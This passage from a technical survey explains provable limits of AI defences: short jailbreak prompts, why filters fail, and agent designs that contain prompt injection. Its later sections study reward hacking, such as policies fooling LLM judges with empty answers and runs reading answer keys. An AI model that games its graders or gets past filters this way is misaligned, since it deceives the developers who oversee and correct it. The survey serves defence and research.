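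with a confidence the designer chooses. Both functions approach $s/N$ as the data grow. The lower bound requires that the protected places lie inside $A$, but the upper bound holds even if they do not.

In one example with 500 artificial data points, the attacker could move each point anywhere within a small disc. For a predictor trained without protection, the count was 24, and the probability of failure under attack was between 1.6% and 11%, with 99.99% confidence. Protecting five places in each disc lowered the count to 7 and the upper bound on the probability of failure to 5.5%, but it made the band 13% wider, so the predictions were less precise.

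This guarantee covers attacks left out of training and needs no separate test data. It also avoids the expansion function that Dai and colleagues' bound depends on. But somebody still has to name the region $A$ before computing the bound, so the bound doesn't cover attacks that nobody thought of. A designer can check many regions. With 20 regions at 99.99% confidence each, the chance that any of the bounds is wrong is at most 0.2%.

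The theorem assumes that the training points are drawn independently from the same source as the points the predictor will receive in use, before any attack alters them. It also assumes that, for a given input, no single value has a positive probability of being the correct output. Sensor readings may meet both conditions, but jailbreaks do not meet the first because they do not start from an ordinary input. Campi and colleagues extend the theory to a wider class of optimization methods, but the extension does not provide a way to certify language models.

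### Why training may not remove a behaviour completely

Other theorems show that certain kinds of defence must fail, provided their assumptions hold. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied models trained to avoid some unwanted behaviour. They treat the model's distribution over texts as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

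$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+.$$

Training can make $\alpha$ extremely small. A prompt, however, changes the weights of the two parts. Text that is more probable under $P_-$ than under $P_+$ shifts weight towards $P_-$, in the same way that evidence shifts belief between two hypotheses. If each sentence can supply at least $\beta$ units of such evidence on average, there is a prompt that makes the whole model behave nearly as badly as $P_-$, and its length in sentences is

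$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log4\Big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the remaining gap in behaviour, on a scale from −1 to 1.

This result is discouraging because the required prompt length grows only logarithmically as the bad part's weight shrinks. From experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues suggest values of 18 to 30 for $\log(1/\alpha)$ and 5 to 20 for $\beta$. These values put the bad part's weight between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion, yet with a gap of 0.1, a prompt of about one to seven sentences is enough. Generating 1,000 answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds at most about 1.4 sentences to the required prompt.

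The theorem depends on three main assumptions: the bad part has some weight, however little; it behaves badly after every possible prompt; and it remains distinguishable from the good part however long the text becomes. The first is plausible for a model whose training only discouraged a behaviour. The other two are much harder to check, and they already contain much of the conclusion, because they assume that something reliably bad is present and that text can single it out. A language model gives almost any sentence some tiny probability, but this doesn't mean that it contains a separate part that always misbehaves.

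Wolf and colleagues could not extract the two parts from a real model, so they used a retrained copy of Llama 2 as a stand-in for the bad part. The original model shifted towards the copy's behaviour at roughly the predicted rate. This supports the mechanism in one older model, for a few behaviours such as disagreeableness, but does not show that the assumptions hold for current systems. The theorem also covers only a model with fixed weights that responds to a prompt, not a system that screens the model's answers or adjusts its activations while it runs.

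### Limits on detection and filtering

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that detecting attacked inputs is closely related to classifying them correctly, even though a detector only has to raise an alarm. Suppose a system accepts every ordinary image, and for any change up to size $\epsilon$ either rejects the result or labels it correctly. One could use that system to build a classifier that withstands every change up to $\epsilon/2$.

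1. Take the altered image, which is within $\epsilon/2$ of some original.
2. Search everything within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered image for an image that the system accepts. The original is in this range, so there is at least one.
3. Return the label of whichever accepted image the search finds. It is at most $\epsilon$ from the original, so its label must be correct.

The search in the second step would take far too long to run, so this is not a practical way to build a classifier. A fast detector might still be easier to build than a fast classifier. The argument is useful for checking published claims. Tramèr applied it to 14 detectors and found that 12 of the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any known. More likely, the tests had missed attacks, as happened with the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017. The argument works with any measure of distance but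 requires one, so it does not apply directly to jailbreaks.

For language models, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter that screens prompts cannot block every harmful one if it is much faster than the model. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which use cryptography to hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. A puzzle is quick to make, but opening it takes a long series of steps that, as far as anyone knows, cannot be shortened or run in parallel. A model with enough time can open the puzzle and follow the harmful request inside, but a much faster filter cannot open it or even detect it, because the puzzle is encoded in the choice among many equally natural wordings.

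So for any source of varied, innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. Filters in real systems are often that much faster, because a filter that cost as much to run as the model would double the running cost. The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers generally accept but nobody has proved.

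The language model in the theorem is less realistic. Ball and colleagues constructed it for the proof and grant that its behaviour may be contrived. They argue that flaws that looked artificial have caused real losses, such as one that cost users of the Ethereum cryptocurrency more than $60 million in 2016. Even so, the theorem shows only that some models defeat every fast filter, so their conclusion that filters outside the model cannot achieve safety goes further than the theorem.

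A second theorem covers filters on the model's answers. It allows the filter more computing time than the model, but assumes that the filter cannot compute whether an answer is harmful. That assumption could hold for a business plan whose bad effects appear only years later, but it fits poorly when an answer contains a password or a well-known recipe for a poison. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

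### Limiting what a successful attack can do

The proofs about networks cover very small sets of inputs, and the negative results suggest that broader guarantees will be hard to find. Some designers of agents therefore assume that the language model will sometimes obey an attacker, and instead prove properties of the ordinary program around it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the guiding principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

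One way to do this is Willison's dual-LLM pattern. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. CaMeL, the system in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), also keeps untrusted content away from the component that plans tool calls. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) combines this separation with labels that follow each piece of data through the system. Its agent, FIDES, would handle a request to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague as follows.

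1. The planning model, which has seen only the user's request, asks for the three emails.
2. The system labels the emails as untrusted and stores them. The planning model sees only a name for the stored text.
3. The planning model asks the quarantined model to summarise whatever is stored under that name. The system stores the summary with the same label.
4. The planning model asks to send the stored summary to the colleague. The system checks the labels against a fixed policy, then sends it.

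An instruction hidden in an email can reach only the quarantined model. It may corrupt the summary, but it cannot change the recipient or trigger another message. The policy can also limit who sees the data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, a text based on both can go only to Bob and Carol.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace in which adaptive searches broke many other defences. Without the policy checks, attacks succeeded against all the agents tested, including FIDES. The attacks came from a fixed benchmark, so this result alone is weak evidence. The design of the policy check is better evidence, because the check is an ordinary program and no wording in an email can make it ignore a label.

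In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) verified a guarantee of this kind with software that checks each step of a proof. The proof compares an agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing more from it than from the imaginary one. An assistant that sends its owner's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting passes, because the imaginary agent would send it too, but the assistant fails if a hidden instruction can make it add a password reset code.

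The main theorem concerns a monitor that permanently removes every tool an injected instruction could call, no later than when the agent first reads untrusted text. The agent is then secure however the model chooses which instructions to obey, provided that each injected instruction causes only one tool call and that when the model obeys does not depend on secrets or on the monitor's replies. Removing the tools later is not enough, because the model may already have obeyed an injected instruction.

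Asking the user for permission can fail as well. If approval covers the next message of any kind, an injected message can use up the approval before the intended message is sent. Having the user approve the exact text prevents this, but an attacker who can time the messages may still find out whether a secret is identical to the approved reply.

### What these designs cost and leave open

An agent that loses its email tool after reading a message cannot reply to that message. Dongol notes that a monitor that blocks every action would satisfy the definition of security, so usefulness needs a separate test. In experiments by Costa and colleagues, an agent with the machinery for hiding text completed 6.3% fewer tasks than a basic agent when no policy was in force. With policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the basic agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more using the reasoning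 model o1. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that agents with labels needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer human approvals than a basic agent while completing the same share of tasks.

The hardest tasks are those where the untrusted text has to influence the action. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in an email, the amount and the account number must come from the email. *PlanGuard* (2026) describes a defence in which an isolated planner can confirm that a payment is expected but cannot check whether the account number is right. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the example of an agent that learns to use a new service from instructions on a web page. Forbidding the agent to follow any instructions it finds would prevent many attacks, but also this ordinary use.

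Designers often allow a small exception for such cases. FIDES can let the quarantined model return a single yes or no to the planner, which limits the attacker's influence to one bit each time. A similar exception that releases one bit of a secret per run can reveal the whole secret over many runs. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so 20 well-chosen bits are enough to reveal it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) advises reviewers to check these deliberate exceptions most closely. FIDES's guarantee also covers only the direct copying of data, so an attacker who can see which tools the agent calls, or when, may still learn something.

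Some designs described as secure depend partly on an assumption about how models behave. *Twin Agent* (2026) passes only short hints from the part of the system that reads untrusted text to the part that acts, and a detector screens each hint. The design is secure only if short injections that fool both the detector and the model are hard to find. That may be true, but only adaptive testing can provide evidence for it.

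Separation also does little against jailbreaks. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages are trustworthy, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Even if a system perfectly separated the user's instructions from outside text, the attacker's request would still count as trusted.

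## What if the optimizer is an AI system or a training process?

In the attacks described so far, a user or an outsider wanted the model to fail. A developer can accidentally cause the same kind of failure by training one AI system to get high scores from another. Hendrycks and Mazeika had this case in mind when they wrote of optimizers instead of attackers. In their example, one system has learned to score actions as a proxy for human values, and a second system has to choose actions that score highly. If the proxy overrates some harmful actions, the second system will tend to find them.

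Many developers already train chatbots in a simple version of this arrangement. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A reward model, which is a language model adapted to output a number, learns to predict their choices. If it gives answers $a$ and $b$ the scores $r(a)$ and $r(b)$, the predicted probability that a person prefers $a$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}},$$

so a lead of 2 points means about 88%. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot, which researchers call the policy, to raise its score. The policy writes several answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

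Suppose longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, and the reward model learned to favour length. When the policy occasionally pads an answer, the reward model scores it too highly, and training makes padding more common. The policy does not need to intend to deceive, or to represent the difference between a good answer and an overrated one, because training reinforces both in the same way.

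Hendrycks and Mazeika hope that a proxy could become so hard to game that the optimizer would have to pursue the real objective. On this view, the proxy may still contain errors, as long as finding them takes more effort than doing the task well.

### How training differs from a human attacker

| | Person attacking a chatbot | Training against a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A particular forbidden output | The highest score, whether the answer deserves it or not |
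| Access | Usually final outputs only | A score for every answer; the developer also has the weights |
| Budget | Often tens or hundreds of attempts | Tens of thousands of answers even in a small run |
| Feedback | A refusal or an answer, and perhaps a ban | An exact number each time, with no risk in failing |
| Inspection | The attacker reads the answers | People may read only a small sample |
| Range of search | Can switch to an entirely new approach | Mostly builds on what the policy already writes |

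The most obvious difference is the number of attempts. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a small experiment on policies that solve mathematics problems, each run has 76,800 scored answers (300 steps, 32 problems per step and 8 answers per problem). The evolutionary search that broke most defences against prompt injection had at most 800 queries per scenario.

An error exploited in training also has longer-lasting consequences than a jailbreak, because it changes the policy's weights and can affect every user. A jailbreak affects one conversation until somebody repeats it. The search for errors is narrower in training, though, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy has already produced.

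### Measuring the damage

Measuring this effect with human ratings would have required a very large number of them, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labeled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized policies from the GPT-3 family against the proxies and recorded how the gold score changed.

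They optimized in two ways. In best-of-$n$ selection, the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score, so nobody changes the policy's weights. The other method was reinforcement learning. To measure how far each had moved from the original policy $\pi_0$, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\Big],$$

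which is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the new policy $\pi$ favours answers that used to be rare. For best-of-$n$ it is $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance, the gold reward followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ determines the early gain and $\beta$ determines the later damage. With the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the first curve gives these results.

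| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

True reward is highest when the answer with the best proxy score is chosen from 147 answers. When it is chosen from 24 million, it is on average no better than an answer picked at random, although its proxy score is far higher. A developer who watched only the proxy score would see steady progress as the number of answers grew.

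Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-$n$ curve after testing up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning had to move the policy much further for the same gain or loss. When they plotted gold reward against the proxy's score instead of distance, the two methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### Larger reward models and more data

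For best-of-$n$, the true reward peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, where it equals $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. In the invented example, halving $\beta$ doubles the peak reward to 2 and moves it to $d=4$, so the developer could usefully choose among 24 million answers instead of 147. Larger reward models had a similar effect, because $\beta$ fell smoothly with size for both methods. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same $\alpha$ for every size.

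The size of the policy mattered less than they had expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better. But its gold reward peaked at nearly the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is mildly reassuring about larger policies, but the evidence comes mainly from two sizes of a model family from 2020.

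More comparisons helped too, although Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the limit on the KL divergence and $p$ the share of answers relevant to a given question, the average gain in true reward is at most

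$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more optimization cannot raise this ceiling. With $p=1$, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only 37%. For best-of-$n$, where KL grows with $\log n$, ten times as much data justifies choosing among roughly ten times as many answers.

Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per question. The peak gold reward closely followed the square root of $\log M$, though a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. The theory assumes that one answer's reward gives no information about another's, whereas real reward models are useful because they generalise to new answers. The slow growth is well supported for this kind of selection, but Aouad and colleagues have not tested it with human preferences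 or with policies trained by reinforcement learning.

### Why the true reward falls

The simplest explanation is random error. Suppose the proxy's score is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both following bell curves centred on zero. Among answers with a proxy score of $s$, the average true reward is

$$s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 has an average true reward of 2. The developer gets half the reward that the proxy indicated, but with noise of this kind, a higher score still means a better answer on average.

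Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, length may be a good sign of quality among ordinary answers but not among extremely long ones. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Similarly, some image classifiers withstand random noise but not changes found by search.

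The experiment treats the gold model's judgment as correct by definition, so it leaves out an important source of error, human misjudgment. People can prefer an answer that only appears to meet their needs, and a proxy that predicted their choices perfectly would reproduce that mistake.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fitted the results of these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for the true reward. Correcting for length did not eliminate the decline.

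### Learned graders in 2025 and 2026

Developers now often use a language model as the judge and give it written instructions on what to reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the sum of true quality, noise and biases, such as a preference for long or flattering answers. Reward hacking occurs when optimization raises the bias term while true quality stays the same or falls.

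Some of these biases are crude. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested ten nearly empty answers on a range of judges. GPT-4o accepted punctuation-only answers up to 35% of the time. The researchers' own judges accepted almost none of the ten, but that test used a fixed set of answers. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a policy can also discover such answers on its own during training and end up writing little else.

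Giving the judge the correct answer may not prevent this. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a policy was trained on school mathematics problems, and a small language model that was given the correct answers scored its work. The score rose sharply, but accuracy on test problems peaked early. The policy had begun adding surplus brackets and made-up HTML tags. With a penalty on steep gradients during training, a weaker judge did as well as a stronger one without the penalty. The method assumes that true quality changes gradually between similar answers, which may not hold when only one answer is right.

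An optimizer can exploit a judge without changing any weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote a model's prompt to improve the model's score from an LLM judge. The program settled on a prompt that made the model open every explanation with an uninformative stock passage full of terms the judge rewarded. The judge was also less accurate than it had seemed. It agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune its instructions, but on 51.9% of the full set of 54.

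In the same project, some runs scored 100% because they read the answer key, while honest runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. Better file permissions would prevent this but would not correct a judge that overrates certain words. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends distinguishing such cases and warns against inferring a general effect of model size from rates of reward hacking. But it cites one suggestive comparison, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited a tool-use benchmark in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%.

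### Does alignment depend on robust proxies?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that most alignment proposals rely on "helper" models that train or check a main system. If the main system can exploit its helper, the proposal fails. The essay rates five approaches and describes the ratings as subjective.

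| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| AI systems that help people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Improving an imitator by letting it consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools that audit a finished model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

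The incentive is strongest when the helper supplies the training signal, because training then rewards higher scores. Auditing tools carry less risk as long as nobody trains on their results. But if a developer adjusts the training and tries again each time a model fails an audit, the developer is slowly searching for a model that passes.

#### "Training searches weakly"

One reply is that training is a poor attacker, and *Which Loopholes Get Found?* gives this some support. The paper trained policies against a judge built to accept any answer written outside the required box. One policy began to exploit the judge from step 150, after about 300 such answers. Another, which had not been seeded with such answers, produced only 5 in 76,800 and never learned to exploit the judge. At that rate, it would have needed a run 60 times as long to produce 300, and they would have been much more spread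 out.

FAR.AI argues that weak searches are often sufficient. Many algorithms for finding adversarial examples are much simpler than the networks they fool. In the Go experiments, an opponent that started with random weights learned to beat a superhuman program decisively after 0.3% of that program's training time, or 6% for a hardened version. The policies that discovered empty answers and surplus brackets also did so through ordinary training. A search's weakness therefore protects a proxy when the proxy's errors lie far from anything the policy writes, but developers seldom know whether they do. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, so their curves may not hold for models that can.

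#### "Developers can stop early"

True reward rises before it falls, so a developer can stop near the peak. Developers also commonly subtract a penalty from the reward based on the model's KL divergence from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping early and gave no better gold reward at a given KL divergence, though they suspected that this result depended on their settings.

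Stopping at the peak requires a way to detect it. Gao and colleagues had a gold model, but a real developer has to pay people to rate samples during training. That is practical for chatbot answers, but much less so for work that people can't judge reliably. Stopping also gives up any further improvement the task allows.

A limit on distance protects against rare disasters only with some methods. Suppose the original policy gives a catastrophic answer to some question once in a million times. Choosing the best of 147 answers can raise this to at most 147 in a million, since one of the candidates has to be that answer. Reinforcement learning at the same distance, $d=2$, has no such cap. If $q$ is the original probability and $p$ the new one, the KL limit of 4 requires only that

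$$p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\le 4,$$

which allows $p$ to reach about one third. Best-of-$n$ with a modest $n$ therefore gives a much firmer guarantee, at the cost of writing $n$ answers every time.

Developers can also keep collecting human comparisons and retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds of retraining adds $\beta d\log k$ to the true reward. Like other repairs, this works only if people notice the exploitation in time.

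#### "A good system would not look for the errors"

Some critics think it is a mistake to picture an optimizer as attacking its own values. A skilled manipulator can talk some people into almost anything, so people's values aren't robust either, but most people avoid manipulators. An AI system that knew its estimates could be wrong might likewise distrust a plan with a suspiciously high score. A model that only imitates people isn't searching for high scores.

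This is a good argument for imitation, which FAR.AI also rates as one of the safer approaches, although it limits the system to roughly human performance. The argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, where the selection happens outside the policy and does not depend on what the policy would choose to look for. A system that plans by scoring thousands of options and taking the best is doing best-of-$n$ on its own judgment, whatever its intentions. It would have to limit that search deliberately, and nobody has shown that training reliably makes systems do so. Even an imitator becomes an optimizer if its user keeps only the highest-scoring output in a billion.

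#### Working with helpers that can fail

The FAR.AI essay gives a 20% chance that researchers will solve adversarial robustness before AI becomes powerful enough to transform society, and a 35% chance that they never will. It counts the problem as solved once nobody can practically exploit systems to cause a catastrophe, so less serious errors may remain. In its example, a self-driving car's reward model gives 1 point for arriving, 3 for circling the block when certain stickers appear on road signs, and −10 for crashing. Someone who places the stickers can waste the passenger's time, but crashing still earns the car the lowest reward.

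The essay therefore favours alignment methods that tolerate faulty helpers. Developers could stop the main system from querying any helper that does not supply its training signal, and use several helpers that work in different ways, so that one may detect a problem when the others fail. For a helper that does supply the signal, the essay suggests periodically returning the main system to an earlier checkpoint and retraining it with the current helper. The helper then only has to avoid being fooled repeatedly by the same trick. A large difference between the old and new versions of the main system would also suggest that the old one had been exploiting the helper.
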